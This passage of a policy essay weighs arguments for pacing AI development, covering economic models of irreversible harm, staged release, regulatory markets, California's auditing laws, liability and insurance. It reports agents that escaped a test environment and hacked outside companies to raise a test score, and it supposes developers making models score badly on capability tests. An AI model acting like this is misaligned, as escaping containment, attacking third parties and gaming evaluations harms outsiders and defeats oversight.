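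A better objection is that people can create substitutes. Wind and solar power could not compete with coal for a long time, and governments subsidised them until they could. Drago hopes that AI tools that assist workers, or systems built for one scientific problem, might similarly come to compete with machines that replace workers. Barnett and colleagues reply that a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, while a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Drago admits that he cannot guarantee his approach will work, and robots probably would outcompete people with better tools at cleaning rooms.

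How often machines replace workers depends partly on the law. In many countries, an employer pays tax on a cleaner's wages but gets a tax deduction for buying a machine. Barnett and colleagues call the economic incentives "unavoidable", but legislators help shape those incentives through the tax code. Barnett and colleagues could answer that a country that taxes robots heavily will lose business to one that does not. That is a serious difficulty, and the dispute then becomes whether states can agree with one another. Past failures reflect the institutions states had at the time, and institutions can improve. But if they improve too slowly, Barnett and colleagues will still be right about AI.

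### From inevitable to permissible

If full automation is inevitable, trying to prevent it forever is futile, but automation might still be bad, and people might still do wrong by bringing it about sooner. Similarly, a doctor who shortens a patient's life by ten years can't defend himself by pointing out that every patient dies eventually.

Barnett and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and argue separately that full automation is desirable because it would bring abundance, speed up invention and produce cures that could lengthen billions of lives. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described "technodeterminist", objects that they give this a paragraph and a half and no evidence. Yet they need this part of the argument more than the rest, because by their own account the remaining choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. A company that hastens automation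 changes when it arrives, so it needs a reason to think that sooner is better.

Drago mocks them for recruiting engineers to bring about something they consider inevitable, and compares them to Karl Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history and wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one. The comparison is a little unfair, since a person can consistently try to speed up something he believes will happen anyway. But if he thinks his work affects when it happens, he is responsible for that effect. Drago makes a stronger point when he compares blaming the incentives to saying one was just following orders.

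It is far from obvious that sooner is better, even on Barnett's own estimates. In an article from earlier in 2025, quoted by Drago, Barnett put the chance that wages would fall below subsistence level at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize answers that people could live on other income, because rich countries already redistribute heavily through taxes and welfare, and full automation would leave far more to share. That may be true, but the good outcome would then depend on tax laws and welfare programmes, which are the kind of collective decisions that are supposed to matter little if determinism is true.

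Drago doubts that governments would stay generous to citizens whose work they no longer needed, and points to oil states whose rulers grew rich while their people stayed poor. *Water Above the Ocean* argues that determinism itself supports this worry. If the way a society produces things shapes how it treats its members, an economy that can do without human labour is a reason for alarm.

The same essay argues that even if technology has a fixed destination, the route still matters. Britain, for example, was bound to lose its empire. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, whereas independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. A faster transition to automation would likewise leave less time to plan and adapt. The essay also acknowledges that people will die in road accidents that self-driving cars would have prevented if unions had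 not delayed the cars.

Barnett and colleagues nearly concede that the route can be steered. They write that forgoing a transformative technology entirely seems beyond human power, but that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". This leaves governments free to decide who may use a technology, who pays when it does harm, how to tax the proceeds and, for a time, how fast it develops. Amodei asked for a slower pace, not for anyone to renounce AI, so the determinist argument hardly applies to his proposal. His supporters still have to answer the claim that delay would lead to deaths, with an estimate of how many lives the extra time might save.

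## The case for deciding deliberately

Delay can lead to deaths, so anyone who wants society to set the pace has to show that competitors would otherwise go faster than is good for the people affected. The usual argument starts with who is harmed and whether the harm can be undone.

### Harm to others and harm that lasts

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction, such as the harm to children who swallowed lead from other people's cars. A firm weighs its own gains against its own losses, so it tends to do too much of what harms others and too little of what benefits them for free. A vaccine also protects people who never had the injection, so a government may want more of it, sooner, than the market would supply. Externalities are therefore a reason to make decisions collectively, but some of those decisions will speed up a technology.

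A tax or damages could correct the price of the smelter's tin. These remedies work less well when harm is irreversible, because people learn of their mistake too late to undo it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, gives the example of bombs, which people will always know how to build once they have learnt.

Irreversible harm can make waiting worthwhile, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology has an 80% chance of being harmless and yielding 10 a year for ten years, and a 20% chance of causing a permanent loss of 300. If a benefit next year counts for as much as one today, adopting the technology now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

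Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is harmful. Society would then adopt a harmless technology a year late, gaining 90, or reject a harmful one and lose nothing. The expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 90 = 72. The delay reduces the expected benefit by 8 but avoids an expected loss of 60.

For a firm that bears only a tenth of the loss, adopting now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74 and waiting is worth 72, so it adopts now. The firm can agree with everybody else about the probabilities and still make a choice that is much worse for society.

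In this example, the firm would choose to wait even if the law made it bear only a fifth of the loss, because adopting now would then be worth 68 to it. This supports relying on general liability law, as Dickinson and others would. But as with the laboratory that lets a virus escape, the damage may exceed what the firm owns, and a firm worth only 30 would still adopt now.

Irreversibility can also count against regulation. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) describes earlier research that weighed the sunk costs of an environmental rule against the lasting benefit of preventing damage. A power company that has fitted expensive filters can't get its money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. Delay can also cause permanent losses, as when a patient dies while regulators are studying a cure. Deciding whether to regulate therefore requires comparing the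 size of the permanent losses on both sides.

### Why a company cannot simply wait alone

A scrupulous company that waited alone would lose customers to its rivals and hardly delay the technology, just as Bell would hardly have delayed the telephone by waiting, since Gray was developing one too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation among AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone held back.

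If AI companies agreed to slow down together, they might break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might prevent a coordinated pause in AI development. Companies may therefore need the state's permission even for a voluntary joint slowdown. A legal rule would also bind companies that refused to join, which a private agreement cannot do.

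### What AI developers have asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. A few days later, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

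According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the letter urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI supported the letter, saying that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

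The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that if companies and governments don't prepare in advance, they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. *Radical Optionality* makes a similar case from the Collingridge dilemma. A government that acts early may write bad rules because it knows too little, and one that acts late may no longer be able to change much. Building the capacity to act helps with both problems, because it lets a government put off the decision without losing the chance to make it. Even someone who expects AI to go well could accept this, just as people pay for a fire brigade without expecting a fire. People who fear a too-powerful authority will be harder to persuade, since someone could misuse that capacity.

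In September Amodei went further and asked for a slowdown now. The first of his two reasons is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, which are then better at building the next ones. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026, and that progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

His second reason is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reports that they did so to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The two companies had no part in the test, so the harm to them was an externality. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable group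 of agents with equally bad aims could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of their agents. The forecast is Amodei's judgement, and it depends on how quickly the agents improve and how well people defend their computers in the meantime.

Amodei proposes three steps:

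- Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
- AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
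- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In his second essay, Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The laws he outlines there would add risk assessments, testing and audits to the speed limits. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, because legislation is slow.

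The same article notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so Amodei has a commercial interest in how people see his company. He also writes that coordinated pacing would let leading developers work on safety without giving up their commercial advantage, which a trailing rival may reasonably find suspicious. This conflict of interest is a reason to let somebody other than the leading companies write the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are a bad idea.

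Amodei's argument depends most on what people would do with the extra time. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak to misbehave in instructive ways. Studying them to understand the risks of later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He says researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the numerical example, he thinks a year's wait would reveal much more now than it would have in 2023. He also expects researchers to use the time to make the systems safer, which the example leaves out.

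### Why gradual adoption can be best

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a mathematical model of this kind of choice. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the new technology can't switch back. They suggest schools as an example, since it may be impossible to remove language models from classrooms even after it becomes clear that pupils learn less. They also assume that a more capable technology does more damage.

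Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes it less likely that there will ever be one, so no news is good news. When the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a planner who cares about everyone should adopt it in a given sector once

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)].

N and O are the yearly outputs of the new and old technologies, so the left side is what the sector gains now by switching. The right side is what it risks. Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike, and η is the probability that the sector would then be stuck. The bracket contains a stuck sector's losses, which are the old technology's output plus damage of δ times the new one's output. The old technology's output grows at rate g and the new one's at rate G. Dividing by ρ − g or ρ − G adds up the losses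 over all future years, with later years discounted at rate ρ.

As the years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows, so the condition holds in more and more sectors. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first. A planner might allow AI to subtitle films long before allowing it to run the electricity grid. Adoption is usually slow at first and then accelerates, because the planner allows the technology into riskier sectors only when a disaster has become unlikely.

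In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. If a sector cannot abandon a harmful technology, the damage grows as the technology becomes more powerful. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, the present value of that damage is about 71 times the first year's net damage if the technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Faster growth also makes a short delay less important, since most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result applies only when the damage exceeds what the technology produces. When the damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Even with large damage, faster growth can speed up adoption for a while, because the new technology becomes more attractive sooner.

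In their numerical illustration, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, half the sectors that have adopted the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. On the best path, the technology takes about 40 years to reach every sector if it grows by 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

Those figures shouldn't be taken as advice about AI. The illustration assumes that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive, so each quiet year lowers the estimated risk only slightly. By their formula, 20 quiet years reduce the probability of disaster from 20 per cent to about 8. Someone who thinks that AI's dangers would appear within two or three years would get a much faster path from the same model. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the right values are very uncertain.

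The conclusion about private firms depends less on these numbers. A firm uses the same formula as the planner, but its δ includes only the damage it would bear itself. This makes the right side smaller, so the firm switches too early. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, so the sector that ought to wait longest could be among the first to switch.

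A tax on using the technology could correct this if each sector paid for the expected damage that its firms ignore. A single tax rate for all sectors would slow adoption but could not improve the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Alternatively, a regulator could bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it has proved fairly safe, and let the others choose freely. The regulator would then have to know roughly which sectors could do the most harm, which is much less than Hayek's planner had to know but more than a lead ban requires.

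### When people learn only by using the technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology. They defend this assumption by saying that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. If the assumption is wrong, waiting loses much of its value. If a year's wait teaches nothing in the earlier example, society adopts the technology a year later with the same risk. That is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12, compared with 20 for adopting at once.

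In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) makes this objection precise. He calls learning that comes with time alone "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a real harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so if nobody adopts it, no harm is discovered in that period.

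Suppose that the technology brings a benefit of 10 in each period, but has a 0.4 probability of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 30 in each period. Someone who could never learn whether it is harmful would expect to lose 2 in each period and would reject it. But if everyone uses it in the first period, society finds out. If society can then abandon a harmful technology, it expects to lose 2 in the first period and gain 6 in the second. Full adoption is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period, because it lets society learn whether to keep the technology.

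Gans's results are more mixed when adoption is irreversible. An optimistic planner should hold back somewhat, because universal use would reveal a harm only after everyone was stuck with it. A pessimistic planner who would otherwise reject the technology may do better to allow a little adoption to learn whether it is harmful. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for a wider public, says that learning by use turns the precautionary argument "on its head" and leaves no reason to delay. That is too strong, because Gans's optimistic planner has a reason to delay when adoption is irreversible.

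Which model fits AI better depends on the harm. Gans points out that laboratory testing works well for medicines and many physical products, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. AI may make homework harder to assess and discourage pupils, or it may give them good personal tutors, and a test without real classrooms is unlikely to show which effect is larger. But testers can investigate before release whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus. Testing can also cause harm itself, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies during a test.

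### Pilots and staged release

Most tests reveal something, but not everything. In the example, a year's delay is worth more than immediate adoption if it has more than about a 13 per cent chance of exposing the harm. The threshold is low because the possible loss is much larger than one year's benefit. A delay in which nobody investigates would still fall below that threshold.

When harms appear only in use, a pilot can provide most of the information at a fraction of the risk. Suppose society tries the technology in a tenth of the country for a year. If it is harmless, the pilot yields 1 and full adoption then yields 90. If it is harmful, the loss is 30 instead of 300, and the technology goes no further. The pilot's expected value is 0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 30 = 66.8, far better than immediate adoption and only a little worse than a test that shows whether the technology is harmful before anyone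 uses it. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a Project Syndicate article, also favours small-scale experiments over a pause.

This calculation relies on two of the conditions for trial and error, that the harm stays local and that it shows up in time. Harm from an engineered virus may spread, and harm from leaded petrol would have shown up too late. If either condition fails completely, the pilot is worth only 12.8, less than adopting at once, because society postpones most of the benefits and keeps all the risk. A government considering a pilot should therefore first ask whether it could contain the harm and how long the harm would take to appear.

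In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by waiting with learning by using the technology. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that such a limit gives society the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator knows neither what the firm has learnt nor exactly how the firm's interests differ from society's.

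This reasoning partly answers the knowledge problem, because the regulator can use the firm's private knowledge without collecting it. The firm in the model has more to gain from success, or less to lose from disaster, than society does. If even such a firm stays below the limit, it has probably seen something worrying, and society benefits from its caution.

The proof doesn't cover a firm that is more cautious than society, such as a vaccine maker afraid of lawsuits, and a cap would not speed it up. The regulator still has to choose the limit, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should decide it and how to enforce it. They think in hindsight that the 2023 call for a pause was premature.

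In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that liability after the event does better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. He is probably right about harms that a firm can pay for and a court can trace, and slowing the release of a technology would be unnecessary in those cases. The case for staged release is strongest where a step is hard to reverse. An AI developer could first give a new model to outside testers, then offer it to customers on its own servers, and let anyone download it only at the end, if at all. Only the last stage is irreversible, so regulators could allow the first two fairly quickly and require much stronger evidence before the third.

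## The case for public goals and competing means

Under staged release, officials decide at each step whether a technology may go further. Alternatively, the public can set a goal or a limit and let companies compete over how to meet it. Supporters of this approach reject the choice between a plan and a market. They think a legislature is well placed to decide how much harm people should have to bear, but badly placed to know which machine or method will reduce it most cheaply. Hayek accepted general rules against certain harms, so his followers need not object. The best-known example is the American effort against acid rain.

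### A market in sulphur dioxide

Coal-burning power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which makes rain acidic and forms fine particles that damage people's lungs and hearts. In 1990 Congress decided to cut the country's annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. It also permanently capped emissions from power stations at just under 9 million tons a year, a limit that took full effect in 2010.

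The Environmental Protection Agency turned the cap into permits, each good for one ton. It gave most of them free to existing power stations, according to how much fuel they had burned. Owners could use their permits, sell them or save them for a later year. Instruments in the chimneys measured the emissions, and after each year owners had to hand over one permit for every ton emitted. Owners with too few permits paid a fine of $2,000 for each missing ton, which rose with inflation, and had to make up the shortfall the next year.

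Suppose two power companies must each cut their emissions by 10 tons. One can do it for $100 a ton by switching to cleaner coal, while the other has old boilers and would have to spend $500 a ton. If both make equal cuts, the total cost is 10 × 100 + 10 × 500 = $6,000. If they may trade, the first company can cut all 20 tons for $2,000 and sell 10 spare permits to the second. At $300 a permit, the second company pays $3,000 instead of $5,000. The first spends $2,000 and receives $3,000, so it gains $1,000 instead of spending $1,000. Each company is $2,000 better off, and total emissions are the same.

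The scheme avoids much of the knowledge problem because each company compares its own costs with the price of a permit, and the agency never has to find out what those costs are. A 1977 law, by contrast, had in effect made new coal-fired stations install scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of the smoke, even where cleaner coal would have cut sulphur emissions for less.

The economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins reviewed the results in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013). Power stations' emissions fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, although they generated 25 per cent more electricity from coal. Estimates of the savings compared with conventional rules vary widely, from 15 to 90 per cent, because nobody knows exactly which rules Congress would otherwise have passed. Railway deregulation also contributed to these results, because it had made it cheap to carry low-sulphur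 coal from Wyoming to the Midwest.

One flaw in the permits was that they treated every ton of emissions as equal, although a ton released upwind of a city does more harm than a ton released in the desert. *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Ron Chan and colleagues, 2018) estimated that in 2002 the programme saved about $200 million compared with a uniform standard. But stations in the thinly populated West had sold permits to stations in the East, where more people breathed the smoke. The study estimated that the damage to health was about $2.4 billion greater than if every station had kept to its own allocation. The programme as a whole still did far more good than harm, because total emissions fell so much.

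### Private regulators under public licence

Nobody has a permit scheme ready for AI, but several people have proposed other ways to combine public goals with private competition. The most developed proposal comes from Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets* (2026) starts from two weaknesses in existing regulation. Legislators and officials struggle to translate their aims into technical requirements for AI, so most governments have turned to outside standards bodies. But many of the decisions these bodies make are about values, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for efficiency, and the industry experts on their committees don't answer to voters.

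Their solution is a new kind of company, the private regulator. The government sets the outcomes it wants, either as a number, such as the share of fraudulent payments that a bank's system lets through, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes. Every company the scheme covers has to buy the services of a licensed regulator. A private regulator might write rules and fine those who break them, as a public agency would. It might also invent better methods, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems.

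Hadfield and Clark expect competition among private regulators to bring in funding for inventions that governments are unlikely to make themselves. A private regulator could also hold licences from several countries, and one country could accept tests carried out under another's licence. Governments could then cooperate without first agreeing on a single detailed rulebook.

The danger is that private regulators will compete by being lenient, because companies that have to buy regulation want to buy as little as possible. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, whatever the true figure. Esther Duflo and colleagues described a two-year experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a random group of factories, they assigned the auditors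 by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

Hadfield and Clark would have the government audit the private regulators and judge them by results. That should work for payment fraud, because a bank handles millions of payments and a lax regulator's record will soon look worse. It works badly for rare disasters. Suppose the companies under a strict regulator have a 0.5 per cent chance of a disaster each year, and those under a lenient one have a 2 per cent chance. The strict regulator has about a 98 per cent chance of five years without a disaster, and the lenient one has about a 90 per cent chance. A government that looked only at disasters would probably renew both licences.

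The government would therefore have to test private regulators in some other way. For instance, its engineers could plant a dangerous fault in an AI model and see which regulators find it. This would require public experts who understand the technology nearly as well as the private regulators do. The scheme spares the government from writing detailed rules, but it reduces the need for public expertise less than it first appears to.

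### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Hadfield and Clark would compel companies to take part, while the policy analyst Dean Ball would let them choose. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that government authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that meet a higher standard of care than the law normally demands. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing their models. If a swindler used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue the swindler but not the developer.

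Ball's proposal gives the public less control over the goal than a regulatory market does. He borrows Hayek's distinction between an order built around procedures and one built around goals, and he prefers procedures. Government would decide which private bodies may certify and which harms the bargain covers, mainly physical injury and loss of property. Those bodies would work out what good care involves and compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

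They would also certify companies rather than single models. Ball points out that developers now change their models almost weekly, and that legal thresholds based on a model's characteristics missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from additional late-stage training. A certifier that examines the whole company can look at models the company uses only internally. It could also relay safety information between rivals, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

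Developers will join if they expect the protection to save them more than certification costs. If certification costs $20 million and a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in claims over misuse, it will join. If courts seldom blame developers for what customers do, the developer may expect to pay only $5 million and will stay out. So the voluntary scheme needs a strong liability law behind it, even though it rewards developers by exempting them from that law.

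Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but a lax certifier would do more damage under it than in a regulatory market that leaves liability unchanged. If a customer misused a carelessly built model, the victim would have no claim against the company that built it. The liability exemption covers only misuse by customers, so it would presumably not have protected OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face, because no customer had asked them to.

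### What California enacted

In September 2026 California passed two laws that grew partly out of this debate. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the source of Senate Bill 813. The bill's first version, which was close to his bargain, gave developers civil immunity for harms caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows that by May 2025 legislators had weakened the immunity to a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

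The final law contains neither. Under GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven skill in assessing AI risks, but developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it calls the meaning unclear. If an audit found a fault and the developer ignored it, the audit might well help the plaintiff.

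From 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law to register first. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company within the past twelve months. California has therefore provided for auditors, but without the compulsion that Hadfield and Clark want or most of the reward that Ball wants.

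Business groups objected that the laws came too early. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws. At a hearing on AB 1405, according to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce said that auditors lacked objective standards and that a registry without them would create distrust. The Chamber has a point. Registration shows that an auditor is formally independent, not that its tests detect danger. But standards seldom appear before anyone has tried to apply them, and SB 813 requires the agency to convene safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify some standards.

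SB 813 lets a verifier accept a market-rate fee from the developer it examines, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. But the developer can still hire a different verifier the next year. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

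On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027, eight months earlier than the law required, and to consult experts on stronger measures. Hadfield was one of the four experts, and the recommendations that followed in November look much like a regulatory market. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give the state their unredacted findings. The recommendations will be binding only if the legislature passes them.

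CalMatters reports that the experts also want the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, instead of letting developers choose the auditors. The Gujarat experiment supports this idea. But if the state assigns the work at random, an auditor who invents a better test wins no extra customers. The state could keep some competition by planting faults and giving more work to the auditors who find more of them.

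### Liability with compulsory insurance

Liability law requires less of the state than licensing does. A legislature or court establishes that whoever causes damage must pay for it, and companies decide how to avoid causing it. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and the damage may exceed that, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory. Compulsory insurance addresses this by making companies buy cover before they act.

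In the earlier example, a firm worth only 30 immediately adopted a technology with an 80 per cent chance of yielding 100 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 300. If the law requires the firm to insure against the full loss, a fair premium is 0.2 × 300 = 60, and adopting immediately is worth 0.8 × 100 − 60 = 20. Waiting a year is still worth 72, so the firm waits.

The insurer also becomes an inspector with its own money at stake. Steam boilers often exploded in nineteenth-century America, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. An insurer that approved a dangerous boiler would have to pay if it exploded. Private regulators who collect a fee but bear none of the loss don't have this reason to be strict.

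But boilers burst often enough for insurers to learn the odds, and each explosion damaged only one neighbourhood. Insurers have little experience of AI disasters, so the premium may be a guess. Many customers may also use the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims on the same day, and some losses are too large for any insurer to cover.

Nuclear power shows how a state can handle part of this problem. American law requires each nuclear plant operator to carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to care whether the others are safe. AI developers could form a similar pool. But Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. If an accident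 in the United States cost that much, Congress would have to decide who paid the rest.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that a company pays for the uninsurable risk while the company still exists. If a minor accident had a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the extra award would be $1 billion. The logic is sound, but a court would have to estimate that probability, and experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of a hundred. The remedy also works only if a smaller accident happens first.

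The summer's incidents may show how much existing law covers. According to CalMatters, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the same week that Newsom's experts issued their report. The suit seeks to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks that its agents had carried out. A ruling would help insurers price cover for such attacks, but it would help them much less in pricing cover for a disaster.

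### The lack of a unit

Congress could cap sulphur dioxide emissions because engineers can measure them, but there is no agreed unit of AI safety. Regulatory markets look most promising for particular uses of AI, where a government can count accidents per million kilometres driven or false accusations per thousand fraud alerts. No single number measures the danger of a general model that can write poems, run a business or attack a computer network.

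Computing power is the easiest substitute to measure, since training a large model takes many chips and a lot of electricity. But the same amount of computing can train a model that predicts the weather or one that helps design a virus. A fixed cap would also loosen as algorithms improve. Ball estimates that AI algorithms become around 400 per cent more efficient each year, so a developer could get about five times as much from the same computing after one year and about 25 times as much after two.

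A regulator could instead cap how well models perform on tests of dangerous abilities. Developers would then have a reason to make their models score badly, for instance by removing only the skills the tests measure and leaving similar ones intact. Keeping the tests secret and changing them reduces this problem, but makes it harder for a company to know in advance whether it is obeying the law.

The Californian recommendation closest to a sulphur-style cap concerns AI systems that help design their successors. The state would gain the power to limit this work, and developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate it. That disclosure would do part of the job of the instruments that measured emissions in the chimneys. Even with accurate measurements, tradable permits would be a bad idea here. Trading is harmless when a ton of emissions does the same damage wherever a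 company emits it. But the danger from self-improving AI may depend on how much of the work happens in one place, and trading could let the richest developer buy everybody else's permits.

### Speeding up protective technologies

A government can also set a goal without limiting anyone. In the early 2000s the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", or speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing those that endanger them. *Differential Technology Development*, by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), distinguishes technologies that make a dangerous one safer, defend against it or replace it. For an engineered virus, these might include better laboratory locks and alarms, air filters in schools, and research methods that don't need a dangerous virus. Buterin and Drago apply much the same idea to AI.

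Governments have a well-tried way to fund public goals without choosing which company will meet them. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major killer of young children in poor countries. The donors set the goal, and companies competed to meet it. Any company could earn the money if independent experts found that its vaccine met a published standard and it agreed to keep selling to those countries at a low price. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that three vaccines qualified, that more than 150 million children received one, and that they saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The first two vaccines were already far along in development, so the money probably did more to get factories built than to encourage discoveries.

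This approach partly avoids the problem that an AI model's safety has no unit of measurement. A laboratory can measure what share of viruses an air filter removes, so a government can promise to buy a million filters that remove 99 per cent. The approach also doesn't require rivals to agree, because a company that refuses to slow down can't stop others from building filters.

Many tools, however, can both protect people and endanger them. An AI system that finds software flaws helps a hospital repair its computers, but it also helps a thief break into them. A developer can give the hospital a few months' head start, but this only helps if someone at the hospital installs the repairs.

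## Does selection favour what is good for people?

A program that finds software flaws will spread if enough people buy it, whether the buyers run hospitals or steal from them. People who compare markets to evolution usually make the stronger claim that the technologies that spread are, on the whole, good for people. Biologists can describe exactly how a type spreads, and their description shows what would have to be true for this claim to hold.

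### What selection increases

Suppose several types of firm share a market. The replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published in 1978, describes how their shares change:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

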